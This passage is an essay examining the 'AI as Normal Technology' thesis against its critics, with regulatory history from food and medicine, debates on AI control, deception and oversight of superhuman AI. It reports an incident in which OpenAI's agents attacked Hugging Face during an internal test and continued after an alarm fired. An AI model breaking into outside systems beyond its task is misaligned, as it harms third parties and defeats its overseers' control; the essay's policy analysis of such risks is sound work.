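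This also shapes their view of deception. An AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it important ones. If it robbed a shop when its owner sent it for paperclips, its developers would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that only pretended to behave would pass such trials. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem" because developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI to catch it, and protect the systems that a deceptive model might attack.

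On competition, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to history. Meatpackers, steamboat owners, mine owners and early airlines cut corners on safety because the harm fell on other people. Once regulators held the companies responsible for that harm, Narayanan and Kapoor say, they stopped competing in this way. They point to self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, has outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. They admit that social media went badly. Everyone can see a car crash, they say, but it is hard to prove that an app caused a particular harm.

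"AI as Normal Technology" opposes an FDA for AI models. It argues that people can't identify most risks before a model is in use, and that licences would leave a few companies in control, so one flaw or theft could do enormous damage. It favours resilience, which means preparing to limit the harm when something goes wrong, including through reports of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and better defences against hackers. The paper doesn't cover military AI.

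The history of food supports much of this, but not the claim that regulation ends the race. American meat had been under federal inspection for more than 80 years when Jack in the Box's hamburgers killed four children. The claim that risks come mainly from use also looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents tools and a route to the internet is a kind of use, but slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not delay that kind of use.

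### What they have conceded, and to whom

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without giving it good goals is not even particularly hard. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself.

The central question for Narayanan and Kapoor's main critics is whether advanced AI breaks the analogy. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overcome whatever limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits are outside the computer. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of medical treatments, which often need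 trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however clever their inventor is. This is a good reason to expect cures to come slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of harms, because harmful uses such as hacking don't require clinical trials.

The two sides then published their points of agreement in Asterisk in November 2025, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of AI rapidly taking over AI research. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI good goals, that tests often miss bad ones, and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They also agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, companies built and used "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan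 and Kapoor don't expect this. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035, so events may settle much of the dispute fairly soon.

To test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, Narayanan's team gave each one a few thousand dollars and research problems that scientists had worked on but not yet published, then asked those scientists to judge the results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports the early finding that agents can't yet do such research. That finding rests on two case studies, and Narayanan has written that AI might overcome these limitations in the near future.

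He made that remark in a comment on Anthropic's September figures, where he also moved closer to the critics on policy. He argued that people don't need to check every task as long as they step in often enough to steer the whole process. That control could break down if AI could design and build its own successors without them. He now thinks regulating this closed loop is more important and more practical than limiting computing power. Such regulation would restrict how companies develop AI, whereas the original essay had praised regulators for focusing on how people use it.

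In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between computer security experts and AI safety researchers on the summer's break-ins. They note that the safety researchers largely treated the incidents as a crisis over AI's goals. Kapoor and Narayanan's framework implies that OpenAI should have contained the agents whatever goals the agents had. The earlier warnings at OpenAI support this, since the company could have stopped the test in June without solving any deep problem.

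A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a simpler objection in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, arguing that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to replace people in much of their work over the next few decades. The objection is partly about a title, but it matters here because the history of food and medicine is a less useful guide if AI becomes able to do the regulators' jobs too.

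### More capable than the people in charge

Conjecture claimed in 2023 that people have experience building safe systems when the systems stay within the human range of ability. That seems to exclude systems more capable than the people overseeing them, but regulators have often overseen such systems. Merck as a whole, for example, could do far more than any FDA reviewer. People also use machines that surpass them at a single job. Narayanan and Kapoor mention nuclear reactors, where automatic controls react faster than any operator but people remain in charge of the plant.

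But Conjecture's qualifier is right about the agents inside those companies. They were all human, and regulators depended on that. Employees kept memos that lawyers could later demand, and the threat of prison could frighten them. They worked at human speed, so a company could still be doing much the same thing when a ten-year case ended. Frances Kelsey and Clair Patterson could understand the evidence they obtained as well as the companies' scientists could. Overseers might have none of these advantages with an AI that was better than people at everything.

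Keeping each AI at a human level would not be enough either. If 1,000 copies worked 100 times as fast as a person, in a year they would do 100,000 years' worth of one person's work. Conjecture's plan would therefore need to limit the number of copies and their speed as well as their ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. Better AI also makes the overseers more capable, so they need not fall behind. Hugging Face's staff caught OpenAI's agents with the help of AI tools. But OpenAI had better models than Hugging Face and still let the test continue after its own alarm went off, so good tools don't help if nobody acts on what they find. *AI 2027* predicts that controls of this kind will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

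Food and medicine offer no example of people controlling something that surpassed them in every ability. The cases where the gap was smaller are discouraging. The companies that sold Vioxx, OxyContin and leaded petrol knew much more than the people who were supposed to check them, and sales continued for years after the first serious warnings.
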